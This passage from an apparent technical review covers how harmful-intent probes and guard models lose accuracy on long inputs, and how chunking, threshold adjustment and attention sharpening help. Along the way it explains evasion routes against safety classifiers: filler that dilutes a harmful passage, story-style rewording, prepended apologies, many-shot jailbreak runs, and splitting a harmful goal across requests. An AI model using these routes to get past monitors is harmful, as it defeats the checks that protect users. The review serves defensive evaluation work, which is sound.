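Smoothing does not prevent all false alarms from individual words. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) give the example of a novelist who asks whether "Neo-Ebola" sounds believable as a fictional disease. The type of probe from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues flags the question. He, Sel and colleagues argue that training that emphasizes the highest-scoring tokens or windows teaches a probe to look for alarming terms, which also appear in harmless expert discussions.

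Their alternative averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows and penalizes uneven scores in harmless training examples. They measured roughly the average recall at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, weighted toward the low end. On a set of biology conversations, with Llama 3.1 as the monitored model, their probe scored 68%. A probe of the type Kramár and colleagues selected scored 20%, so the best design for million-token code prompts can perform poorly on expert conversations.

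The eight windows being averaged can overlap heavily. Each window starts one token after the last, so eight in a row cover only 23 tokens. One harmful sentence can therefore be enough to produce a high score, which helps recall, but a harmless sentence full of technical terms can produce one too. Using 16 windows instead of eight lowered performance because weaker windows diluted the strongest ones. The method has also not been tested on very long inputs, since these weapons-related exchanges averaged about 3,000 tokens.

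When the evidence is spread through a text, averaging scores can work better than taking the maximum. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognize "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. Attention-weighted and mean pooling beat the maximum and the maximum of rolling means, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which covers environmental, social and governance topics, reports that maximum pooling did best on the social and governance tasks, while reading only the last token did best on the environmental one.

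Changing the pooling rule after training can also make a probe less accurate. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that probes trained on the last token of a text performed worse in all six comparisons when scored by the maximum over all tokens. In the Gemini study, a probe trained with attention weighting but run with maximum pooling had a false-alarm rate of 44.0% on long inputs, compared with 7.8% for a probe trained and run with maximum pooling.

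The processing before pooling also matters. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a study of detecting false statements by language models, maximum pooling of raw activations did worse than mean pooling in nine of 12 tests. When a small network processed each token first, maximum pooling beat mean pooling in all 12.

### Passing uncertain inputs to a language model

A cascade runs a probe on every input and a more expensive classifier on only some of them. Kramár and colleagues' cascade accepts the probe's verdict if the score is below a lower threshold or above an upper one, and sends the remaining inputs to a prompted Gemini model. With Flash as the second classifier, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error overlap. The paper gives two figures for the share of inputs sent to Flash at the best setting, 8% and about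 3%.

McKenzie and colleagues also send the inputs with the least certain probe scores to a language model, but then average the two classifiers' scores. This worked better than either classifier alone, even when the language model was the weaker of the two, which suggests that the classifiers make different mistakes.

In Anthropic's cascade, the probe scores every exchange and sends those above a single threshold to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then uses a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores to decide the result. In a month-long trial on real traffic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier and the full system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to the computation required, down from 23.7% for its earlier classifiers.

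With one threshold, exchanges that the probe scores as harmless are never passed to the second classifier. If the probe misses 10% of harmful inputs of a certain length, the cascade misses at least 10% of them, however good the second classifier is. Developers can lower the probe's threshold to reduce these misses, because a false alarm at this stage uses extra computing time instead of blocking a user.

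For long inputs, that computing time can be substantial. Suppose an application receives 990 inputs of 1,000 tokens and ten of 900,000. The ten long inputs contain about 90% of the tokens. If the probe raises false alarms on only those ten, it passes on 1% of the inputs, but the second classifier has to read about 90% of the text. Developers therefore need to measure the fraction of tokens the probe passes on, as well as the fraction of inputs.

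## Harmless openings and long runs of examples

A classifier can give different verdicts on two inputs of the same length, with the same harmful passage in the same place, if the filler around the passage differs. The filler's topic or tone may make the whole input look more or less risky, and a long run of examples can change how a language model handles the rest of the text.

### Filler on the same topic

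In the main test by Chen and colleagues, recall was 1.7 to 4.5 percentage points higher in filler on a related topic than in random filler at all eight lengths. The difference was largest at 1,024 and 2,048 words, and it was two to three times as large for replies as for prompts. The only clear exception among the 15 sets of results was gpt-oss-safeguard.

Chen and colleagues call this a priming effect. They suggest that related text keeps ideas about risk active in the model, while a passage surrounded by random text loses attention more easily.

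Another possibility is that the models treat the related filler as evidence of risk. The filler for a harmful request about poison, for example, may be about toxicology. No guard model in the filtering step flagged any chunk of filler on its own, but some chunks may have come close to being flagged, and the longest inputs contain roughly 100 chunks. In the masking test, the models flagged 24% of inputs in which the harmful passage was fully masked.

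False positive rates would help distinguish these explanations. If related filler itself looks risky, models should also flag more harmless passages surrounded by it. The benchmark contains harmless passages in both kinds of filler, but Chen and colleagues report only unsafe recall for this comparison.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* measures how harmless documents affect safety classifiers in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a common technique in which software looks up documents related to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. The researchers added five Wikipedia documents to each of 6,795 harmful questions and tested three versions of Llama Guard and two gpt-oss models. On average, 10.9% of the verdicts changed, and 72% of those changes were from a correct "unsafe" to "safe".

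They also tested 1,569 harmless questions from test sets designed to provoke false alarms. About 14% of these verdicts changed, but only a third of the changes were from "safe" to "unsafe". The documents therefore mostly pushed verdicts toward "safe", whether or not the question was harmful. The paper suggests that classifiers may associate informational text with safety, or default to "safe" when extra text makes them uncertain.

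A single document caused most of the effect, and adding more, up to ten, changed little in most of the classifiers. If the documents worked mainly by diluting attention, ten should have had a much larger effect than one.

In the RAG study, replacing relevant documents with random ones made verdicts on harmful questions change less often in Llama Guard 3 and both gpt-oss models, but more often in Llama Guard 2 and 4. These results agree with those of Chen and colleagues on Llama Guard 4 and on gpt-oss-safeguard, which is built on gpt-oss, but conflict with theirs on Llama Guard 3. The conflict may arise because the RAG study selected Wikipedia text by shared words, while Chen and colleagues matched their filtered text by meaning.

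### Conversation, code and Chinese text

Chen and colleagues also put 800 passages, half of them harmful, into three other kinds of filler: real chatbot conversations, program code and Chinese Wikipedia articles. The table shows the average unsafe recall of six guard models. The last row gives their average from the main test, which used more passages.

| Filler | 256 words | 32,768 words | Loss |
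|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 68.7% | 27.3% | 41 points |
| Program code | 83.7% | 49.0% | 35 points |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7% | 38.7% | 33 points |
| English Wikipedia | 78.6% | 28.8% | 50 points |

Recall fell sharply in every kind of filler, but it also differed greatly between kinds of filler at the same length. The models caught 15 to 27 percentage points more of the harmful passages in code than in conversations at the five lengths with published figures. Those figures are consistent with a total of only 50 harmful passages per length, but the passages were the same in both fillers, and recall was higher in code at all five lengths.

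A harmful request may be easier to miss in a conversation than among lines of code because it looks like the other requests in the conversation. This would fit Liu's finding that filler in the same format as the target is especially distracting. If so, similar topics and similar formats could have opposite effects.

Guard models might also flag code more readily whether or not it contains anything harmful. Chen and colleagues report an average F1 of 68% for code and 47% for conversations. These scores do not rule out that explanation, because a classifier that flagged every input would have an F1 of 67% on a test set that is half harmful.

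### Apologies and storytelling

Two studies from 2025 tested how wording affects safety judges, language models that researchers use to assess other models' replies. Neither study moved the same wording to different places in a reply, so neither measured the effect of position.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 general language models which of two replies was safer, or whether they tied. In one test, the replies were identical except for an apology that the researchers added to the start of one, so they considered a tie the correct answer. The middle column of the table gives the percentage of judgments for the apologetic reply minus the percentage for the original.

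The last column comes from a more realistic test, in which the judges compared replies from two different models. It shows how much a model's win rate changed when the researchers added an apology to all its replies.

| Judge | Identical replies | Replies from different models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 points | +15 points |
| GPT-4o | +83 points | +13 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 points | +10 points |
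| Llama 3 (70B) | +66 points | +6 points |
| Mistral Large | +39 points | +1 point |
| Command R Plus | −2 points | +1 point |
| Command R | −49 points | −8 points |

The first test exaggerates the problem because the replies differ only in the apology. Even the 15-point shift comes from a choice between two replies, and a judge that picks the apologetic one might still label it unsafe when shown that reply alone. The judges date from 2023 and 2024, so newer models may react differently.

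An offer of further help at the end of a reply had much less effect than an apology at the start. It changed preferences between identical replies by at most 17 points and win rates by at most two. But an apology and an offer of help differ in meaning as well as position, so this doesn't show that openings matter more than endings. Testing that would require moving the apology to the end. The researchers also swapped the order of the two replies, which changed win rates by up to 29 points, but this moved whole replies rather than the wording within them.

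Judges that agreed more often with human raters were not necessarily less sensitive to such wording. A majority vote among three judges, chosen partly for their opposing biases, reduced the effect of the apology but did not remove it.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite entire replies in a different style. They used 100 replies, half of them harmful, and had people label the rewritten replies to check that the rewriting had not changed whether they were harmful. The new labels matched the old ones in at least 99% of cases. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies that four fine-tuned classifiers missed.

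| Classifier | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

WildGuard's increase comes from only five of the 50 harmful replies. (The paper's text gives this increase as 12 points, but its table gives 10.) The three classifiers that missed more harm in stories also had false-positive rates 6 to 8 points lower, so the narrative style made them more likely to label any reply safe, much as Wikipedia documents did in the RAG study. Llama Guard 3 became stricter, and its false-positive rate rose from 12% to 18%.

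The rewriting changed the whole reply, so the results do not show how much the opening contributed. In a separate adversarial test, Eiras and colleagues added harmless text to the original replies. Two classifiers missed more harm when this text came before and after the reply than when it came only after. A third missed less, and WildGuard missed every harmful reply in both cases. The added texts also differed in other ways, so this test does not isolate the effect of the opening either.

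Judges can also give too little weight to context, so a judge that is swayed by an irrelevant apology may still fail to account for a relevant change in the rules. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 general and specialized models as judges. The models could learn from new information in the prompt, but they rarely changed their verdict when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their existing assumptions.

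### How examples change a model's behavior

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. For instance, a model given a list of English words with their French translations will usually translate the next English word. The same ability can undermine safety training. Researchers reported in 2024 that a long run of examples of unsafe behavior can lead a model to continue that behavior.

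The effect grows roughly as a power law in the number of examples, n:

−ln p = C·n^(−α) + K

Here p is the probability the model gives to a response that fits the pattern. As the number of examples grows, −ln p approaches K. C is how far −ln p is above K after one example, and α determines how quickly that gap shrinks. Suppose a model has to learn an unfamiliar but harmless way of labeling film reviews, with C = 2, α = 0.5 and K = 0.1.

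| Examples | −ln p | Probability of the expected label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 12% |
| 4 | 1.10 | 33% |
| 16 | 0.60 | 55% |
| 64 | 0.35 | 70% |
| 256 | 0.23 | 80% |

Quadrupling the number of examples halves the distance to K, so each additional example matters less than the one before. If K is zero, the law is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. C determines the line's intercept, and α determines how steeply it falls.

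*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared the power law with three other formulas. The paper tested seven models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters on tasks that included ordinary reasoning questions and harmful requests. All four formulas fit about equally well. The power law is therefore a useful summary of the data, but its fit is weak evidence about what happens inside the model.

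### Examples as evidence

One of those formulas treats each example as evidence about which task the model is supposed to do. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use a related model, which can be written as:

log-odds = b + γ·n^(1−d)

The log-odds are the logarithm of a ratio, the probability that the model follows the pattern divided by the probability that it does not. They start at b, which is negative if the model would normally avoid the behavior. γ measures how much evidence the examples provide, and d, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later examples. The model becomes more likely than not to follow the pattern when the log-odds pass zero, at n = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−d)).

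Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. In the personality tests, the examples were yes-or-no answers that fit a personality, such as a narcissistic one, and predictions for data left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. A harmless test used sentences from financial news with swapped labels. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) applies the same kind of formula to another harmless task, in which a model infers the structure of a network from examples.

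The formula shows why the type of safety training matters. In the hypothetical example below, b is −6, γ is 1 and d is 0.5 before training. One kind of training lowers b to −8, and another halves γ.

| Examples | Before training | Lower starting point | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12% | 2% | 2% |
| 36 | 50% | 12% | 5% |
| 64 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 144 | 99.8% | 98% | 50% |

Lowering the starting point delays the change in behavior, but enough examples still cause it. Halving γ delays it further in this case, and only a γ of zero would prevent it.

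### Training the answering model to resist

Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. The trained model was less likely to behave unsafely at first, but it still learned to do so when given enough examples. Ordinary safety training therefore seems to work mainly by lowering the initial probability of unsafe behavior.

More specific training can work better. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on about 4,000 inputs. Some contained runs of unsafe examples followed by an appropriate answer, and others were normal conversations or harmless pattern-learning tasks. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning raised the line without changing its slope, but here the slope also flattened. For insults, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, so adding examples no longer made an insult more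 likely. They attribute the better result to training on examples in more than one format.

The fine-tuned model was about as good as the original at learning a harmless task from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous. But its style changed in long, ordinary conversations. Two language models compared the replies and rated the original model's better in 53% of cases and the fine-tuned model's better in 18% to 22%.

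The test inputs were short, at no more than 8,192 tokens. Ackerman and Panickssery give that as the model's context window, although Llama 3.1 can read 128,000. On one set of harmful questions, the slope did not flatten completely, and their extrapolation suggests that the fine-tuned model would start to give harmful answers at about 32,000 tokens. Their training may therefore have only delayed the problem.

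*LongSafety* (2024) introduces a broader set of long training examples. Fine-tuning on it made two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, safer on both long and short inputs. Most of the improvement came in the first 400 training steps.

A single safe example may also offset many harmful ones. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that as harmful examples accumulate in a prompt, they shift the model's internal representations further from those associated with refusal. Adding one fixed example of safe behavior at the end of the prompt made these many-shot attacks much less successful, without retraining the model.

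### The classifier has a different task

All these results are about the model that answers the user. A safety classifier reads the same text but has to label it, so a run of harmful examples is also evidence that the input is harmful and should make detection easier.

Long inputs have varying effects even among models that answer users. An unrelated benchmark with the same name, *LongSafety* (2025), measures how often models respond safely to instructions that come with a long document. Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the document grew. GPT-4o became much less safe with the first 500 words, but changed little as the document grew further. A classifier may follow either pattern or neither, so developers have to test classifiers separately.

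Chen and colleagues tested six guard models on 320 inputs that contain a run of harmful examples followed by a harmful request. Average recall fell from 93.3% at about 4,000 words to 39.4% in the longest group. They label that group 64,000 words, although no input exceeds 58,004. The table shows each model's recall over all lengths.

| Guard model | Recall |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 100% |
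| PolyGuard | 99.7% |
| NemotronGuard V3 | 80.6% |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 75.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.0% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 10.6% |

Harmful text fills the inputs at every length, so a falling share of harmful text is a poor explanation for this decline. All six models caught every input once the researchers split the text into chunks, so the chunks were recognizable as harmful. Recall fell much less in the control with repeated passages, where the share of harmful text also stayed constant.

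The average combines two very different results. In the longest group, Qwen3Guard-Gen caught every input and PolyGuard missed one, so the other four models had an average recall of only about 9%. Qwen3Guard-Gen had no trouble with long inputs full of harmful text, but it lost 54 points when harmless filler surrounded a single harmful passage, so dilution probably caused that drop.

Llama Guard 3 and the two NemotronGuard models must have done well on most of the shorter inputs and failed on nearly all of the longest. Their window of 128,000 tokens should hold about 58,000 words of English, so truncation is not an obvious cause. Llama Guard's template may matter, however, because it limits the assessment to the last message. If the examples appear as earlier turns, the model may treat them as background, and the text it has to classify would then be a small share of the input.

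YuFeng-XGuard failed in another way. About 88% of its outputs were unreadable, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the examples taking over the model's behavior. The percentages correspond to 282 unreadable outputs, 34 correct verdicts of "unsafe" and four verdicts of "safe". An application that blocks inputs with unreadable verdicts would have stopped all but those four.

Through in-context learning, a long run of questions and answers may lead a guard model to continue the pattern instead of giving a verdict. In-context learning explains a "safe" verdict less well, because the examples show an assistant answering harmful questions, not a classifier labeling them safe. None of these studies fits the power law to guard model verdicts, so it is unclear whether guard models' errors grow in the same way as those of answering models.

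If the answering model and the guard model both get worse on the same inputs, more harmful requests get past both. Suppose the answering model complies with 2% of harmful requests at 4,000 words and 50% at 64,000. If its guard has the average recall of these guard models and the two systems fail independently at each length, the share of harmful requests that get past both rises from 0.1% to 30%. Training on long runs of examples might help guard models as it helped Llama 3.1, but Ackerman and Panickssery tried it only on the answering model.

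## Splitting the input and other repairs

Guard models catch most harmful passages in short texts, so one way to check a long input is to cut it into short pieces. Chen and colleagues call this chunked detection. They compare it with a method that adjusts the guard model's attention, and neither requires retraining. Chunked detection recovers most of the recall that guard models lose on long inputs, but it causes many more false alarms.

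### One verdict per chunk

Chunked detection works like this:

1. Software splits the text into chunks of a fixed length.
2. The classifier judges each chunk as if it were the whole input.
3. The software flags the whole input if the classifier flagged at least one chunk.

If the classifier gives scores, the last step is to compare the highest chunk score with the threshold. Some probes also use the highest score when they pool token scores. For Prompt Guard 2, Meta advises scanning the chunks in parallel. DragonHPC's *dragon.ai.inference.prompt_guard_utils.PromptGuard*, a reference page for software that runs on parallel computers, describes code that does this for Prompt Guard. The code processes up to 16 chunks at a time by default and returns the highest score.

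Splitting the input into chunks makes the harmful passage a larger share of the text the classifier processes at once. A 100-word passage makes up 0.3% of a 32,768-word input but 78% of a 128-word chunk. A chunk from the middle of the document also reaches the classifier in the same form as one from the beginning, so only the passage's position within the chunk still matters, and position matters less in short texts. Splitting should therefore remove most of the position effect, although Chen and colleagues report the results of their repairs by length, not by position.

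### Passages that cross a boundary

If chunks don't overlap, a boundary can cut a harmful passage in two. With 128-word chunks, a 50-word passage stays whole for 79 of its 128 possible starting positions, or 62%. In the worst case, the passage is split evenly, with 25 words in each chunk. Each half is still about 20% of its chunk, but the harm may not be recognizable from that half alone.

Overlapping chunks keep short passages from being split. If each chunk has W words and a new one starts every s words, any passage of up to W − s + 1 words appears whole in at least one chunk. For 128-word chunks that start every 64 words, the limit is 65 words. However, the classifier then reads almost every word twice, and a 32,768-word input has 511 chunks instead of 256.

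The last chunk may be shorter than the rest. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-written text, solves this by adding a full-length chunk that ends where the text ends. It also compares overlaps from 0% to 95%. On average, three detectors did best with 50% overlap and three others with about 20%, but similar overlaps gave similar results. These detectors average the scores of all chunks, and any chunk of an AI-written text can contain evidence. Overlap probably matters more when the evidence is a single short passage.

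Chen and colleagues tested chunks of 64, 128, 256 and 512 words without overlap. In some of their source test sets, the average harmful text is longer than 128 words, so chunk boundaries must have split many harmful passages. Recall was still high, which suggests that classifiers can often detect a harmful passage from a fragment of it.

### How false alarms add up

Each chunk is another chance for a false alarm, as each token is for a probe with maximum pooling. A 32,768-word input has 256 chunks of 128 words. If false alarms occur independently with probability p per chunk, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)²⁵⁶.

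| False-positive rate per chunk | False-positive rate per input |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 23% |
| 1% | 92% |

A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of short texts would seem accurate in an ordinary test, but under this rule it would flag nearly every long document.

The detector in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* scores overlapping 15-word windows and takes the highest score. At its default threshold, it flagged 31% of harmless 100-word emails, 86% of 500-word ones and all of the 2,000-word ones. This formula gives nearly the same figures if the false-positive rate is a constant 2% or so per window.

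False positives increased more slowly in the guard models. The table shows the average false-positive rate of the six models on which Chen and colleagues tested their repairs.

| Input length | 64-word chunks | 128-word chunks | 256-word chunks | 512-word chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 21.8% | 17.8% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| 1,024 words | 30.8% | 24.9% | 20.8% | 16.6% |
| 4,096 words | 44.3% | 35.2% | 27.8% | 22.2% |
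| 16,384 words | 64.2% | 48.9% | 39.1% | 29.7% |
| 32,768 words | 75.5% | 57.7% | 45.4% | 34.9% |

Much of the false alarm rate at 256 words comes from the harmless passages themselves, since some of the source test sets are designed to provoke false alarms. The increase at longer lengths comes mainly from filler. With 128-word chunks, each extra chunk between two and eight caused a false alarm on about 1.5% of the inputs not yet flagged. Between 128 and 256 chunks, this rate was only about 0.15%. It would have stayed constant if the mistakes were independent, so they seem to cluster in certain models or documents. Even so, with 128-word chunks, the guard models flagged more than half of the longest harmless inputs.

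### Recall, F1 and false positives at 32,768 words

Chen and colleagues judge their repairs mainly by F1. At 32,768 words, chunking raised the average F1 across six models from 40.2% to about 78%. The table also gives approximate recall, calculated from F1, the false-positive rate and the benchmark's mix of 2,200 harmful and 1,600 harmless inputs at each length.

| Chunk size | Chunks | F1 | False-positive rate | Recall |
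|---|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 1 | 40.2% | 16% | 29% |
| 512 words | 64 | 77.5% | 35% | about 79% |
| 256 words | 128 | 78.1% | 45% | about 85% |
| 128 words | 256 | 77.4% | 58% | about 90% |
| 64 words | 512 | 76.1% | 75% | about 95% |

F1 hardly changes between chunk sizes, although the false-positive rate more than doubles. A classifier that flagged every input would have an F1 of 73% on this benchmark, so a score of 78% is only five points better than flagging everything.

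But splitting the input raises recall more than flagging extra inputs at random would. With 256-word chunks, recall was about 85% at a false-positive rate of 45%. If an application left the inputs whole and flagged extra ones at random until it reached the same false-positive rate, recall would rise from 29% to only 54%.

In practice, far fewer inputs are harmful than the benchmark's 58%. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports a harassment rate of 0.88% in production conversations. At that rate, 88 of 10,000 long inputs would be harmful. Without splitting, the guard models would catch about 25 of them and raise nearly 1,600 false alarms. With 256-word chunks, they would catch 75 and raise about 4,500 false alarms, roughly 60 more for each additional harmful input caught. Ordinary traffic may contain fewer confusing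 harmless requests than the benchmark, which would improve these numbers, but ordinary documents are also less clean than the benchmark's filler.

Because F1 depends heavily on this mix, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports recall at a false-positive rate below 10% instead. None of the chunk sizes here meets that limit, even on 256-word inputs.

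On 256-word inputs, F1 fell slightly with chunking, from 82.7% to between 81.5% and 81.9%. It fell to 81.7% even with chunks of 256 or 512 words, which leave these inputs in one piece, so splitting can't have caused that drop. The software may have changed the text in another way, for example by removing line breaks.

### Filler that guard models had already approved

The benchmark's Wikipedia filler favors chunked detection because Chen and colleagues had discarded every piece that a guard model flagged. This removed much of the text most likely to cause false alarms when one flagged chunk is enough to flag the whole input. Some of the remaining text still caused false alarms, perhaps because the new chunks began and ended in different places, or because a fragment looked more harmful without its context. For instance, a paragraph that quotes a threat may look like a threat if the sentence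 introducing the quotation is in the previous chunk.

The tests with other filler partly address this concern, since Chen and colleagues don't describe filtering that text in the same way. These F1 scores are averages over all lengths, after the length-based selection of settings described below.

| Filler | No repair | Chunking | Attention sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 47.0% | 71.0% | 59.0% |
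| Program code | 67.9% | 80.0% | 76.5% |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 57.4% | 74.1% | 67.9% |

Chunking helped with every kind of filler. But flagging every input would score 67%, only four points below the result for conversations. Chen and colleagues don't report false-positive rates for these fillers, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes with wrongly flagging more harmless inputs.

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested the same rule on more realistic documents and found larger problems. The study planted instructions in long research papers, résumés, emails and code, and tested nine detectors. When the detectors judged whole inputs, most either flagged nearly everything or missed nearly everything. Splitting the inputs into smaller segments reduced missed instructions but greatly increased false positives. No detector achieved a good balance between the two errors at any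 segment size.

In *AprielGuard*, Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025) compared their guard model with Prompt Guard 2, which they ran on overlapping chunks. Prompt Guard 2's recall for attacks was similar on public test sets (77%) and on records of AI agents' work (75%), but its false-positive rate was 17% on the public sets and 71% on the agent records. The agent records are up to 32,000 tokens long, so they can contain many more chunks that could be wrongly flagged. Length may not be the only cause, because the records also contain tool calls and other technical text that may resemble attacks.

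### Adjusting the threshold to the number of chunks

A stricter threshold for longer inputs can limit false alarms. To keep the false-positive rate per input at α with N independent chunks, the rate per chunk has to be:

1 − (1 − α)^(1/N)

For α = 5% and N = 256, this is 0.02%, or one false alarm in 5,000 harmless chunks. *TextSeal* (2026), a paper on detecting watermarks in AI-written text, simply divides α by N. The result is nearly the same, and the limit holds even if the mistakes are not independent.

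Both rules require knowing how often the classifier makes very rare mistakes. At a rate of one in 5,000, observing ten false positives takes about 50,000 harmless chunks. A more practical method is to run the whole procedure on harmless documents of each length and choose the threshold that gives the desired false-positive rate. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) tests this on detectors of AI-written text. With a single threshold set on 200-token texts, one detector wrongly flagged 29% of 10-token texts. With a separate threshold for each length, the average false-positive rate was the intended 5% in all 18 combinations tested.

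A stricter threshold also misses more harmful passages, especially when their scores are close to the highest scores in harmless text. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, the default threshold flagged every harmless email at 2,000 words, but a stricter one flagged none of the 500 and still caught 97% of the planted instructions. These instructions all have a similar conditional structure, so they are easier to distinguish from harmless text than the many kinds of harm a guard model has to detect. Chen and colleagues did not vary the threshold, so it is unclear how much of the recall gained from chunking would remain at a false-positive rate of 5%.

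Larger chunks create fewer chances for a false alarm, but the harmful passage makes up less of the chunk that contains it. Requiring two flagged chunks instead of one would cut the 23% false-alarm rate in the earlier example to about 3%, but would miss many passages that fit in a single chunk. An application can also send flagged chunks to a stronger classifier instead of blocking the input immediately.

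### Sharpening attention

Attention-head sharpening leaves the input whole and changes how the guard model reads it. Unlike the earlier amplification experiment, it doesn't require knowing where the harmful passage is. It divides every match score in selected heads by a number τ, called the temperature, before converting the scores into attention weights:

weight of token j = exp(s_j/τ) / Σ exp(s_k/τ)

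A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores, so the tokens that already match best get more of the attention. Chen and colleagues apply it only to heads that attend much more to harmful text than to filler.

In the earlier worked example, a 50-token harmful passage sat among 20,000 filler tokens. Its tokens had match scores 3 higher than the filler's, and it received 5% of the attention. Halving the temperature doubles that difference to 6. Each harmful token then has e⁶ (about 403) times the weight of a filler token, and the passage receives 50% of the attention.

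Sharpening works only if the harmful passage has the highest scores. If ten of the filler tokens had an advantage of 5, halving the temperature would raise attention on the passage from 4.5% to 7.7%, while those ten tokens would receive 85%. This may explain why moderate sharpening worked best. At 32,768 words, sharpening 10% of the heads gave an F1 of 56.2% with τ = 0.5 but 48.6% with τ = 0.1.

The best result from sharpening is well below the 78% from chunking, but sharpening improved F1 even at 256 words, from 82.7% to 84.3%. It also caused fewer false positives than chunking. When the researchers chose the settings by length, the benchmark's overall false-positive rate rose from 16.9% to 21.9% with sharpening and to 29.4% with chunking.

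On two sets of lengthened replies, sharpening lowered false positives by 6 and 9 points while F1 rose by 20 and 15. Changing a threshold can't both reduce false positives and increase recall, so the models must have become better at separating harmful replies from harmless ones. Part of the improvement could come from fewer unreadable answers, which count as errors in both groups.

Chunking works with any classifier, but sharpening requires access to the model's internal calculations, so developers can't use it with a classifier they reach only through an online service.

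### Choosing the setting by length

The best setting depends on the input's length. For inputs of up to 16,384 words, 128-word chunks had the highest average F1 of the four chunk sizes, and 256-word chunks had the highest at 32,768 words. Chen and colleagues therefore built a table for each guard model that lists the best setting, which can be no repair, for every combination of length and type of text (prompt or reply).

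The guard model first judges the whole input. If it flags the input, that verdict stands. Otherwise, the system looks up the setting and checks the input again with chunking or sharpening. The researchers chose the settings on 70% of the benchmark and tested them on the remaining 30% and on four other test sets. The table shows averages across six models.

| Test set | Measure | No repair | Chunking | Sharpening |
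|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyNIAH, held-out part | F1 | 64.9% | 82.0% | 76.4% |
| Runs of harmful examples | Recall | 73.6% | 100% | 79.8% |
| Harmful requests in AI-written text | Recall | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| Lengthened replies, first set | F1 | 51.8% | 78.5% | 71.4% |
| Lengthened replies, second set | F1 | 53.6% | 76.0% | 68.8% |

The perfect recall on runs of harmful examples is plausible because these inputs contain harmful text throughout, giving the classifier many chances to detect it. Splitting also breaks up the long pattern that led YuFeng-XGuard to give unreadable answers. That model's recall rose from 11% to 100% with splitting, but only to 32% with sharpening, which leaves the pattern intact. The two test sets measured by recall contain no harmless inputs, so a classifier that flagged everything would also score 100% on them.

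The gains from chunking differ greatly between models. On average across the five test sets, chunking improved NemotronGuard V3 by 40 points and Qwen3Guard-Gen by less than 2, and left PolyGuard unchanged. Developers whose guard model already handles long inputs well would gain little from chunking, and it would add more computation and false alarms.

Choosing settings by length contributed little to these results. A single fixed chunking setting raised the average over the five test sets from 61.8% to 82.2%, and the full routing system reached 83.6%. Choosing settings for the best F1 on a benchmark where most inputs are harmful also favors settings that flag a lot. Developers of an application with mostly harmless traffic would need to choose the settings again.

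The repairs increase the number of tokens the guard model reads:

| Input length | Chunking | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 1.44 times | 1.48 times |
| 4,096 words | 2.86 times | 1.65 times |
| 32,768 words | 2.94 times | 1.76 times |

Most of the extra processing in sharpening comes from running the input through the model twice. Chunking requires more processing than sharpening because every chunk needs its own copy of the template. If the template has 300 tokens and a 128-word chunk has 170, the guard model processes nearly three times as many tokens as the text contains. Waiting time doesn't necessarily grow in proportion, since chunks can run in parallel and attention takes less computation in short texts.

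### Harm that no single chunk contains

Some texts are harmful only as a whole. Pramod and colleagues formally define one such case, in which a user splits a harmful goal into several requests that together are enough to achieve it, although none is enough alone. A classifier that judged each request separately and correctly would label them all safe, so the any-chunk rule would label the whole set safe too. A more accurate classifier would not solve this problem, because the missing information is in the other chunks. Overlapping the chunks helps only if the related parts are close together.

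The same problem affects replies that depend on the user's question. Developers can attach the question to every chunk of the reply, but this adds tokens and doesn't help when two distant parts of the reply are harmful only in combination.

Anthropic encountered a related weakness in a system that judged prompts and replies separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced it with a classifier that reads each reply together with its prompt and costs about 50% more to run. In adversarial testing, people found 13 serious failures of the old system in 695,000 attempts and two of the new one in 226,000. The failure rate fell by about half, but this could be due to chance, since at the old rate 226,000 attempts would have produced only about four failures.

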